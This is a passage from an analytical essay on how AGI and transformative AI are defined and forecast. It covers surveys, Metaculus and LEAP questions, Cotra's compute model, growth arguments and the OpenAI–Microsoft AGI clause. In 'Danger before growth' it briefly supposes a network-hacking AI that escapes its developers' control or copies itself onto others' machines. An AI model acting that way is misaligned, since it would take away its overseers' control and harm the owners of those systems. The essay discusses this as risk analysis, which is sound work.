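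Respondents may also have associated physical work with occupations but not with tasks, though this would not easily explain the gap between the two forecasts. The survey asked separately about physical tasks, and respondents expected a machine to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house in 17 years. Plumbing and surgery might take longer, but there is no obvious reason they would take the 93 years forecast for occupations.

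Another possibility is that respondents ignored the instruction about feasibility and imagined employers replacing all their staff, which could take many decades longer. Grace and colleagues had noticed signs of this when they tested the questions. Readers can't tell from the published answers how common it was, because someone who misread the question would still give a date.

The most convincing explanation is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last that machines could take over. Someone who has just thought of a very hard job will probably give a late date for all jobs. The HLMI question covered every task without first asking respondents to think of the hardest one, and many seem not to have done so on their own.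 The combined forecast for HLMI was 24 years away, while the forecast for solving long-standing open problems in mathematics was 27 years away, even though HLMI would have to be able to do that too.

This does not make 2116 the better forecast. The jobs people most often named as the last to be automated were in computing and mathematics, where AI has since advanced especially fast. Researchers could test the explanation by asking a random half of survey respondents about full automation without the preliminary questions.

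### The same definition asked in two ways

Even when the definition stayed the same, the answers depended on whether people gave a year or a probability. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the year in which the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The first group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so the published figure gives them equal weight.

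For full automation, the second method has a further problem. The 50% point was 93 years away, but these respondents had usually given no probability for anything beyond 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and used it to estimate the rest. The simplest curve of the type they used is

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $P(t)$ is the probability that the event happens within $t$ years and $\lambda$ sets the speed. If someone gives a 25% chance within 50 years, this curve reaches 50% after about 120 years. If the same person says 30% instead, it reaches 50% after about 97 years. Most people would probably not feel strongly about the difference between 25% and 30%, but here it moves the date by 23 years.

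Curve-fitting does not explain the whole gap, because the gap also appears where forecasts did not require long extrapolation. The forecast probability reached 10% after about 4 years for HLMI and 14 for full automation, and 50% after 24 and 93 years, respectively. Full automation was therefore between three and four times as far away at both points.

The 2023 survey was still the most recent large one in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND. People sometimes date the survey's results to 2025 because a journal did not publish them until October of that year, but respondents answered in the autumn of 2023.

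### Two questions on Metaculus

Surveys ask people what they believe, but they usually do not specify how anyone would decide who was right. Forecasting sites do this with resolution criteria, the written conditions under which a question counts as settled. Two questions from 2020 on the site Metaculus became a common source of dates for AGI. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks about the easier of two standards. The original text of the question, Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), requires a single system that can do four things:

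- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a word refers to (if a cup does not fit in a box because "it" is too wide, what is too wide?);
- do as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
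- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be "unified" enough to, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or say what it sees in the game. This requirement is meant to stop developers from combining four specialised programs and calling the result general.

The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), also requires a unified system, but the Turing test lasts two hours, includes images and audio, and has judges who try to expose the machine with difficult questions. The system must be able to control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must also average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many academic subjects and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems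 on its first attempt.

These conditions have changed. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, also requires at least 75% in every academic subject. That requirement was gone by March 2026, when Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* recorded the Metaculus text. A forecaster who had expected one weak subject to delay the result would then have had reason to forecast an earlier date without any news about AI.

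Either a demonstration or a confident and credible statement by a system's developers that it meets the criteria can settle either question. Under the rules, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses resolve disputes by majority vote.

### How the dates moved

Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts for weak and strong AGI went from about fifty years away to about five, even for the version with robotics. But the dates have not moved steadily in one direction. The median on Anthony's question, the weaker one, was 2 May 2027 in July 2025 and 19 April 2027 that August. By late October it had moved later, to 17 October 2027, and by mid-2026 it was 3 September 2027.

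The median forecast for the harder question was April 2030 in February 2025, June 2033 that October, and September 2032 in March 2026. By mid-2026 it had moved back to 8 November 2030, according to Metaculus, and both questions were still open. The median ended only seven months later than it started, even though AI systems became far more capable over those eighteen months.

Another Metaculus question asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligence will arrive. In mid-2026 its median was 28.1 months. Added to the median date for weak AGI, September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. Medians from different questions do not strictly add up, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Still, forecasters using the ordinary meaning of "general AI" would not expect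 superintelligence to come first. The order makes more sense if some of them were reading the criteria closely and thought it might be a long time before a robot could build the model Ferrari that the general AI question requires.

### The wording and the spirit

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, counted three of the four conditions for weakly general AI as already met. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the equivalent of the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But the question requires a single system to meet all four conditions, and he cited three different models. A newer model could probably match all three results, but someone would have to run the tests.

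Some of Metaculus's conditions are hard to meet for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, which very likely include more than ten SAT exams, and they rarely publish a full list of what they used. In the comments on Manifold's prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader doubted that anyone would remove the exams from a training run just to meet Metaculus's conditions. The Turing tests have a similar problem. A chatbot asked how to make a chemical weapon will probably refuse in a way that few people would, so judges could identify even a brilliant one as a machine. A developer could train a model to imitate a person more closely, but might see no reason to do so.

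The harder question could also remain open long after AI had transformed office work, because a system that did every office job better than people would not qualify if it could not assemble a model car. Someone worried about machines that do AI research or break into computer networks would not want to wait until a system passed that test.

The criteria could also be too easy. All the tests are short, so a system might pass every one and still be unable to run a project for months, which METR's definition of AGI requires. Traders in a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance at 76% that the market's creator would not feel comfortable calling the system that settled the Metaculus question AGI. Only a handful of people had traded, so the number means little, but the market's question is a fair summary of the worry.

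It is hard to know how many forecasters answer the question as written and how many answer what they think it was meant to ask. Careful wording does not completely solve this. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot study about what would happen if AI progress became three times faster. They defined the speedup precisely as faster growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, but some participants' written explanations suggested that they had understood it differently.

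A Metaculus forecast that AGI will arrive around 2030 therefore supports step 1 of the argument for catastrophe only to the extent that these tests measure the abilities that the rest of the argument depends on. Step 2 depends on an ability to do AI research, which neither question requires. Metaculus questions about later events, such as how fast the economy will grow after AGI, have the same problem if forecasters have different systems in mind.

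### LEAP's three scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute, which had earlier organised an adversarial collaboration between people who disagreed about AI risk, started a monthly survey called LEAP in 2025. The panel collects forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). It also includes members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

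Most LEAP questions are about measurable quantities, such as how much of America's electricity AI will use. But one is about AI progress in general, and describes "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks.

Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It resolves most customer complaints and makes songs that listeners judge as good as a major label's. In some modern homes, robots can make coffee and load the dishwasher, though more slowly than most people. AI still rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and its novels need heavy rewriting.

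Yarrow Bouchard, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the slow scenario was close to AGI, if not AGI already, and left no suitable option for people who expected less progress. In the discussion of a post by titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the forum, Bouchard put the chance of reaching even the slow scenario by the end of 2030 at well below one in a thousand. Metaculus forecasters, who tend to expect fast progress, had predicted a reliable household robot for mid-2032. Bouchard worried that calling the scenario "slow" would make panellists treat its progress as a minimum.

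One of LEAP's organisers replied that the question asks which scenario matches reality *best*, so a world with less progress would still count as slow. The instructions also allow for some abilities advancing faster than others. Some panellists had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The organiser added that LEAP should be judged as a collection of questions, several of which let people predict very little progress.

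The reply addresses the missing option but not the label. Murphy and colleagues summarise the slow scenario as a plateau at close to current levels with few improvements, which does not fit a scenario where robots load dishwashers. Two panellists could both have chosen "slow", one because they expected AI to stop improving and the other because they expected it to achieve everything in the description. But calling the scenario AGI is an exaggeration, because an AI that rarely solves hard problems and cannot write a good novel alone would fail METR's definition and most stricter ones.

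Bouchard's forecast looks much too low, at least for software, since AI agents now often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has met the software part of the "slow" scenario for 2030 about four years early. This doesn't cover the household robots, and a panellist asked to pick a single scenario would have to decide how much they count.

### A vote share reported as a probability

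Murphy and colleagues originally reported that, on LEAP's scenario question, the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. But the question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. titotal, who credits Bouchard with noticing the mistake, explained why that percentage can differ from a scenario's probability.

Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it does not. The average vote share she should expect is

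$$0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2 \approx 0.36$$

She should therefore answer 36%, although she believes the chance is 23%. This is her best answer under LEAP's scoring, which penalised the square of the error. If the scoring had penalised the size of the error instead, her best answer would be 20%, because she thinks the less exciting future is more likely and that 20% would vote "rapid" in it.

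Few people would do this calculation in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. The published 23% therefore probably mixes answers to different questions. Gizmodo presented it as the odds that experts gave to the technology leaders' predictions.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording. Its researchers defended asking about the panel because they could score forecasts against a vote in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "really" rapid. They also said that the report's main findings rested on other evidence. Both points are reasonable. titotal suggested also asking each expert for a direct probability, which would show what the expert believes and keep a question that the researchers could score.

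### AGI by majority vote

LEAP used a similar method to ask about AGI in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. AGI would count as having arrived when more than half of the panel agreed that it existed. A footnote in the same announcement seems to set a different standard, describing a system that beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

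The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree on this before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Because the experts' date assumes that AGI arrives this century, an expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%), not 50%. The same expert would give a 50% chance of AGI by some year between 2050 and 2065.

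At about the same time, the Metaculus median for general AI was 2030. The twenty-year difference can't be attributed only to disagreement about how fast AI will improve, because the questions and the forecasters also differed. LEAP's definition covers every non-physical occupation but no robotics, while the Metaculus question requires a system to control a robot and pass a few exams. LEAP forecasters also have to predict when a majority of experts will acknowledge that AGI exists, which could be years after those experts first have good reason to.

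LEAP's forecasts about a narrower measure were much easier to check, because doing so didn't require a vote on whether the result was impressive. METR estimates the length of software tasks that an AI system can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In the same survey, the median expert expected the best system to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

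LEAP also used its scenarios to ask about catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The estimate was 2% if progress up to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. The full description of the slow scenario includes AI considerably more capable than that of 2025, so the 2% is weak evidence of how dangerous experts would consider a real plateau. Someone who takes "slow" to mean a plateau would misread it as the danger from roughly the AI of 2025.

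## Defining advanced AI by its economic effects, 2016–2026

The surveys and forecasting questions all compared machines with people at professions, tasks or exams. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was about to make the risks of advanced AI one of its priorities, tried a definition without that comparison. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) used "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation, was looking for causes that could deeply affect a great many people, so he began with the biggest changes in history and asked whether AI could produce another. People can apply his definition without deciding what intelligence is or whether a machine has feelings.

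Definitions based on economic effects need a threshold for how large the change must be. The world economy nearly tripled between 1760 and 1840, but by one set of estimates it grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, and computers contributed a lot to that growth. On those figures, ordinary software may already have been transformative. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, did not intend the term to cover such software. *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* stresses that the foundation had in mind a change far larger than most talk of a "4th industrial revolution" suggests.

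Karnofsky knew that his definition left a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed one. A system would count if it met any of these descriptions:

- It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that later drives such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, without help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
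- It was itself the main driver of the transition, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

A system could meet one of these and still lack many human abilities. For example, it might transform biology but be useless at everything else. Karnofsky therefore considered transformative AI mostly an easier standard to meet than AGI or HLMI. He put the chance of it within twenty years at 10% or more, citing Müller and Bostrom's survey but relying more on long conversations with three AI researchers, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

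A broader definition of advanced AI raises the probability of reaching it, even if nothing new has been learned about AI. Using a broad definition was reasonable for a foundation that cared about every route to a huge change. But it is a mistake to use Karnofsky's 10% as the probability of step 1 in the argument for catastrophe, because a surveillance system could meet his definition by transforming society without having its own goals or being able to improve itself.

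### "Most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's 2018 charter kept the economic criterion but restored the comparison with humans, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is probably the best-known definition of AGI, and it is vaguer than Karnofsky's 2016 definition.

"Most" is as ambiguous here as it was in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and here it could also refer to a share of wages. In an economy of 100 workers, for example, 80 farm workers might earn $5,000 a year each and 20 office workers $50,000 each. The office workers would earn $1 million of the $1.4 million total, so a system that could do only their jobs would cover 71% of the work by wages but 20% by jobs. Karnofsky named both measures and accepted either, but the charter does not specify one.

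The value of work also changes once machines can do it. In 1800 most people farmed, and machines now do much of the ploughing and threshing better than they did. If "economically valuable" means valuable in 1800, tractors and combine harvesters already come a long way towards meeting the standard, except that they need drivers. A standard based on work that is valuable today would change every time a job became so cheap that nobody paid a person to do it. Karnofsky avoided this problem by specifying the jobs of 2016.

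OpenAI's charter also doesn't mention cost. A system that does legal work better than a lawyer but costs ten times as much would outperform her, yet no firm would replace her with it. The word "outperform" could also refer either to what a system can do or to what it is already doing in the economy, and the second could come many years after the first. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, the company described AGI in a third way, as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert and master more fields than any one person. A system could do that in physics, law and medicine and still be unable to do most of the world's paid work, much of which is physical.

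### Computing power and its price

To make "comparable to the industrial revolution" usable in forecasting, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave it a number in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. The industrial revolution raised the growth of the world economy from about 0.1% a year to about 1%. Cotra therefore defined transformative AI as software that would make the economy grow ten times faster, which from today's 2–3% means 20–30% a year. At that rate the world economy doubles in less than four years. Her definition assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable, so delays by managers or regulators do not affect whether it qualifies.

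Nobody can extrapolate from 3% growth to the date when software could cause 30%. Cotra instead asked when somebody could afford to train such a system. Her method has roughly these steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does. Her central estimate was $10^{15}$ basic calculations a second, with a wide range on either side.
2. Allow for engineers' designs being less efficient than evolution's, which raised the figure to about $10^{16}$.
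3. Estimate how much training a model of that size would need. The answer depends on the *horizon*, meaning how long the model has to act before it gets useful feedback. Each second of horizon adds roughly $10^{30}$ calculations to the total, and she considered horizons from one second to about thirty years.
4. Make other estimates from different biological comparisons, or "anchors". The computation a brain does while a person grows up comes to about $10^{24}$, and that of all animal brains over the course of evolution to about $10^{41}$.
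5. Give each estimate a weight. The three ranges of horizon got 65% between them and the other anchors 25%. The remaining 10%, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, covers the possibility that all of them are far too low.
6. Forecast how quickly algorithms will improve, how quickly computing will get cheaper and how much a company or government would spend on one training run.
7. Find the probability that the required computation is affordable in each year.

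The median was about 2050. The weights in step 5 are little more than educated guesses, but anyone can check the forecasts in step 6 against later data. The method also let people disagree about particular numbers. In a post with Rose Hadshar, the Forecasting Research Institute compared Cotra's inputs with those of forecasters in one of its tournaments, which would have been pointless if Cotra and the forecasters had been arguing about what intelligence is.

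A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on growth rates. If a training run needs $C$ calculations, the largest run today uses $E$, and the effective amount of computation available multiplies by $g$ every year, the wait in years is

$$T = \frac{\log(C/E)}{\log g}$$

Here $g$ is the product of the yearly growth factors for spending, computation per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency. If the gap $C/E$ is $10^{12}$, closing it takes 21.6 years when $g$ is 3.6 and 11.7 years when $g$ is 10.7.

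Those two values of $g$ come from Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026. The first is roughly what Cotra had expected, and the second is what later data suggested. Her forecasts of spending and prices were close, even though she made them before the boom in data centres. But she expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the real figure was about 3. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, and then assumed slower progress for a transformative system. Even the study's rate was only 1.7 times a year. She said in the report that she had spent the least time on this part.

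John Crox put updated figures into a later version of the model, by Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson, and got a median of 2030 instead of 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. Cotra has continued to underestimate progress, as she acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). Yudkowsky was among the critics who had expected this. He distrusted the anchors and thought that AI would arrive sooner, perhaps through some new method that no trend would capture. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that a complicated model could depend on one or two poorly researched numbers. This turned out to be the most useful criticism, though he was mainly worried about a different number.

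Cotra was forecasting software that could raise world growth tenfold, but the retrospective treats her date as a forecast of AGI that now looks about twenty years too late. Davidson notes the difference in a later Open Philanthropy report and says the framework can be used to forecast either. Someone could think that AGI will arrive in 2030, that 20% growth will not be possible before 2050, and that Cotra's median was about right. The data refuted her estimate of algorithmic progress but did not test the assumption that a model with enough computation would transform the economy.

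### Thirty per cent a year

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) defined explosive growth as the world economy growing by more than 30% a year, and asked how likely this was by 2100. According to his shorter *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, the economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30% a year, it would double every two or three years.

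Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy says that income per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, and that this growth has lately slowed if anything. He bases his case for faster growth on the past 10,000 years, over which growth did speed up. One explanation is a loop in which more food supported more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas produced more food. The loop broke around 1900, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. If AI systems could replace workers, extra output could pay for more machines that do research, and the loop would restart without anyone having more children.

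In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson put the chance that AI would cause explosive growth this century at 10% or more. That was cautious for someone at Open Philanthropy. He had earlier put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at about 20%, while his colleague Cotra put it at about 80%.

The main objection is that whatever machines cannot do will hold everything else back. Suppose producing anything requires many tasks in fixed proportions, AI does a share $s$ of them at no cost, and all the workers move to the rest. Each unit of output then needs only $1-s$ as much labour as before, so output can rise by a factor of at most

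$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

| Share of tasks automated | Highest possible output | Yearly growth if this takes 10 years | Yearly growth if this takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 7% | 2% |
| 90% | 10 times | 26% | 8% |
| 95% | 20 times | 35% | 11% |
| 99% | 100 times | 58% | 17% |

In this example, even automating 90% of all work within a decade falls short of explosive growth, but automating 95% is enough to pass the threshold. People who expect AI to do nearly all work may therefore have very different expectations about growth from those who expect it to do all work. The example is too strict, because people can buy more of what becomes cheap and less of what does not. Economists disagree about how far they do so.

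In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus tried to test whether computing was leading to runaway economic growth. If cheap computing could replace other inputs, growth would eventually accelerate without limit. If it could only complement them, computing's share of total spending would shrink as its price fell, and the other inputs would limit growth. Nordhaus worked out which signs of the first case should already be visible in economic statistics and checked for them.

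Productivity growth and wage growth should both have been accelerating, wages because each worker would have more and more machinery to work with, but neither was. Consumers had not shifted their spending towards the goods whose prices were falling fastest. Capital's share of national income had risen, as the theory predicts, and so had information technology's share of capital. But both were rising so slowly that, on his extrapolation, a singularity was about a century away.

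These tests improve on the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky because Nordhaus said in advance which statistics would change his mind, and anyone can repeat the tests as new figures come out. They are weaker as evidence about AI that does not exist yet, because a trend in ordinary computing shows how well spreadsheets and databases have replaced workers, while Davidson's argument was about machines that could do what workers do.

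Forecasters on Metaculus seem to expect bottlenecks even after AGI. In 2026, their median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.41% a year (range 3.38% to 11.6%). That is more than twice the recent rate and would double the economy in just under ten years, but it is far below 30%. Their median forecast for the share of Americans with a job was 39.7%, down from around 60% today. Only about thirty people had answered each question, so the exact numbers don't matter much. But the forecasts show that a person can expect AGI soon, and the loss of a third of American jobs, without expecting transformative AI in Cotra's sense.

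### A contract that depended on AGI

For almost seven years, a lot of money depended on the definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technology. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology were to end if OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to say that AGI had arrived and Microsoft a reason to deny it.

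The contract stayed secret until 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that the 36-page contract defines AGI in almost the same words as the charter. The companies had made an ambiguous sentence from a mission statement into a condition in a commercial agreement.

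By 2023 OpenAI had added a more definite, financial criterion for AGI. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. In the passage that Willison quotes, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

Profits are easier to check than intelligence, but they are a poor measure of what a system can do. If three companies had equally brilliant systems, competition might push prices down until none of them made much money. A company could also earn $100 billion from advertising with a fairly mediocre chatbot that a billion people liked. In a world economy of more than $100 trillion a year, that sum is far too small to indicate another industrial revolution. Because the threshold was the *ability* to generate profits,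 applying it also required a forecast.

The threshold makes more sense as a way to divide money than as a description of AGI. Investors would get their full return before losing their rights, and neither side would have to decide whether a system was AGI.

Under new terms that OpenAI (2025) announced that October, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by the company that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI, but its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would continue sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel had decided. A panel is a sensible answer to the conflict of interest, but it still needs a definition of AGI. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* criticized the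 companies for not saying who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant.

Neither chief executive seemed to like the term. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* noted that in August 2025 Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term". Earlier that year, Satya Nadella of Microsoft had sharply criticized companies for declaring their own AGI milestones. He said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10% a year. The median Metaculus forecaster does not expect growth to reach that rate even five years after AGI.

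When OpenAI took money from new partners in February 2026, it and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved, were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). The definition hardly mattered after 27 April, when OpenAI (2026) announced new terms. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, as did Field (2026) in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*.

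The two companies had strong reasons to want a workable test for AGI, and could afford excellent lawyers and engineers to write one. They tried the charter's wording, then a sum of money, then a panel, and ended up with dates and a cap. They may have chosen these because they wanted predictable payments, not because no good test exists. But anyone who hopes to base a law or treaty on the term could run into the same difficulty.

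Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI also proceeded without a definition of AGI. Musk accused the company of betraying its mission to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. The Information reported that the judge barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail, on the grounds that the case was about a breach of charitable trust, not safety.

### Benchmarks of paid work

Two groups released tests in the autumn of 2025 that come closer to what the charter describes. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine of the industries that contribute most to the American economy. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a patient's care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation compared an AI system's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model in the first results, Anthropic's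 Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 the following March.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural plans, games and data analysis. Half had taken the freelancer more than about eleven hours. Judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work as at least as good as the original. The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and the top score was still below 5% in early 2026.

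Within about a month, AI came close to parity with professionals on GDPval and failed almost every project in the Remote Labor Index, though both tests measured economically valuable work. The Remote Labor Index projects are longer, and many require video, sound or three-dimensional models. A client also has to accept the whole project, so one bad part can lead to the rejection of otherwise good work. GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions and all the necessary files, whereas a large part of many jobs is finding out what somebody wants.

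A rising score on either test is good evidence that AI can do more paid work, but much weaker evidence that it can replace the people who do that work. The early results of the Remote Labor Index are also a poor guide to the models of late 2026, which can work for far longer without help. But both tests measure what AI can do before it is adopted, so they are more useful as warnings than profit or growth figures are.

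### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that people who infer AI's impact directly from its abilities leave out most of the process. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates inventing a method from building products with it and from getting organisations to change how they work. The last step is usually the slowest. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor gained owners little until they redesigned the building and the work inside it. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will also take decades, especially where mistakes can kill people.

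They support this with figures on use. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it rarely, and it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. A transformation that seems well under way when measured by the number of users therefore seems barely to have begun when measured by hours.

People who expect rapid growth reply that AI, unlike electricity, can help with its own adoption. A capable AI agent could rewrite a company's software, train its staff or start a competing company without the old habits. Firms could also add digital workers as fast as they could get chips. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review of the evidence by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, lists exploding AI revenue first and notes further down that AI still struggles to run a business.

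AI revenue can grow very quickly while AI remains a small part of the economy, so for now both sides can cite that growth as support. The share of working hours that AI accounts for will distinguish their forecasts if it keeps multiplying, or if it levels off while the systems keep improving. A company founded and run mostly by AI agents that took customers from established firms would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, because it would show that AI can spread without waiting for those firms to adopt it.

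Some of the disagreement is only about definitions. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they do not deny that AI could eventually change society enormously. Karnofsky's original definition has no time limit, so an AI that took sixty years to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did would be both "normal" and "transformative". It would be transformative by Cotra's measure only if it could also raise growth tenfold. The remaining dispute is over speed, which matters for safety because slow change gives people time to notice and fix problems.

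### Danger before growth

A definition based on economic effects could miss dangers that arise before those effects. Suppose a company builds a system that can break into almost any computer network, and keeps it for internal use. World economic growth stays at 3%, no one loses a job, and the company's profits fall because the system was expensive to build. Measures of actual economic effect would show nothing unusual, yet someone could already steal the system, or it could escape its developers' control. The system might well be an APS system in Carlsmith's sense.

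The same applies to AI that a company uses mainly for its own research. If the intelligence explosion in step 2 happened, much of it could take place inside a few data centres before customers saw the results. National statistics would show the spending on chips, but the other economic effects would appear later, perhaps too late for anyone to act on them.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, and argue that a system gets power mostly when people put it in charge of something. Hospitals, banks and armies can refuse to do that until they have good reason to trust it. On this view, slow adoption is a safeguard, and a system would meet an economic definition of advanced AI at about the time it became dangerous, because a system nobody uses cannot do much harm. This is persuasive for systems that need permission, but a hacker can use AI without an institution's approval, and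 a system that copied itself onto other people's machines would not need approval either.

It helps to define AI by what it could do to the economy if people used it, as Cotra did and as Morris and colleagues proposed for AGI. But the hypothetical hacking system would still not qualify, because breaking into networks adds nothing to growth. Karnofsky's list includes surveillance and weapons, but only once they have become the main driver of a historic transition, and people would need to start worrying about them before then.

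Economic definitions can also lead people to overestimate the danger from an AI. An AI that designed cheap fusion reactors might transform the world economy but have neither the goal nor the means of taking power from anyone.

Regulators who want an earlier signal can use the amount of computation that goes into training, which is known before a system is released. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as computation gets cheaper and algorithms improve. The review by the Institute for Law & AI describes how the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" above a fixed speed in the 1990s, and had to change that speed six times within a decade. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, then two years from now a developer can train a model as good as this year's best with a ninth of the computation. A fixed threshold that covers today's dangerous systems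 would by then miss equally capable ones.

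## Self-improvement redefined as automated AI research, 2021–2026

In 2008, Yudkowsky described self-improvement as a machine rewriting its own methods of thought. From about 2021, forecasters increasingly treated it as AI systems doing the work of the people who build AI systems. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky named a broad version of this PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". The term covers any AI system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially everything people now have to do to speed up science and technology, regardless of how it works internally. It's much easier to check from outside whether a laboratory still needs its scientists than whether a program has changed the way it thinks.

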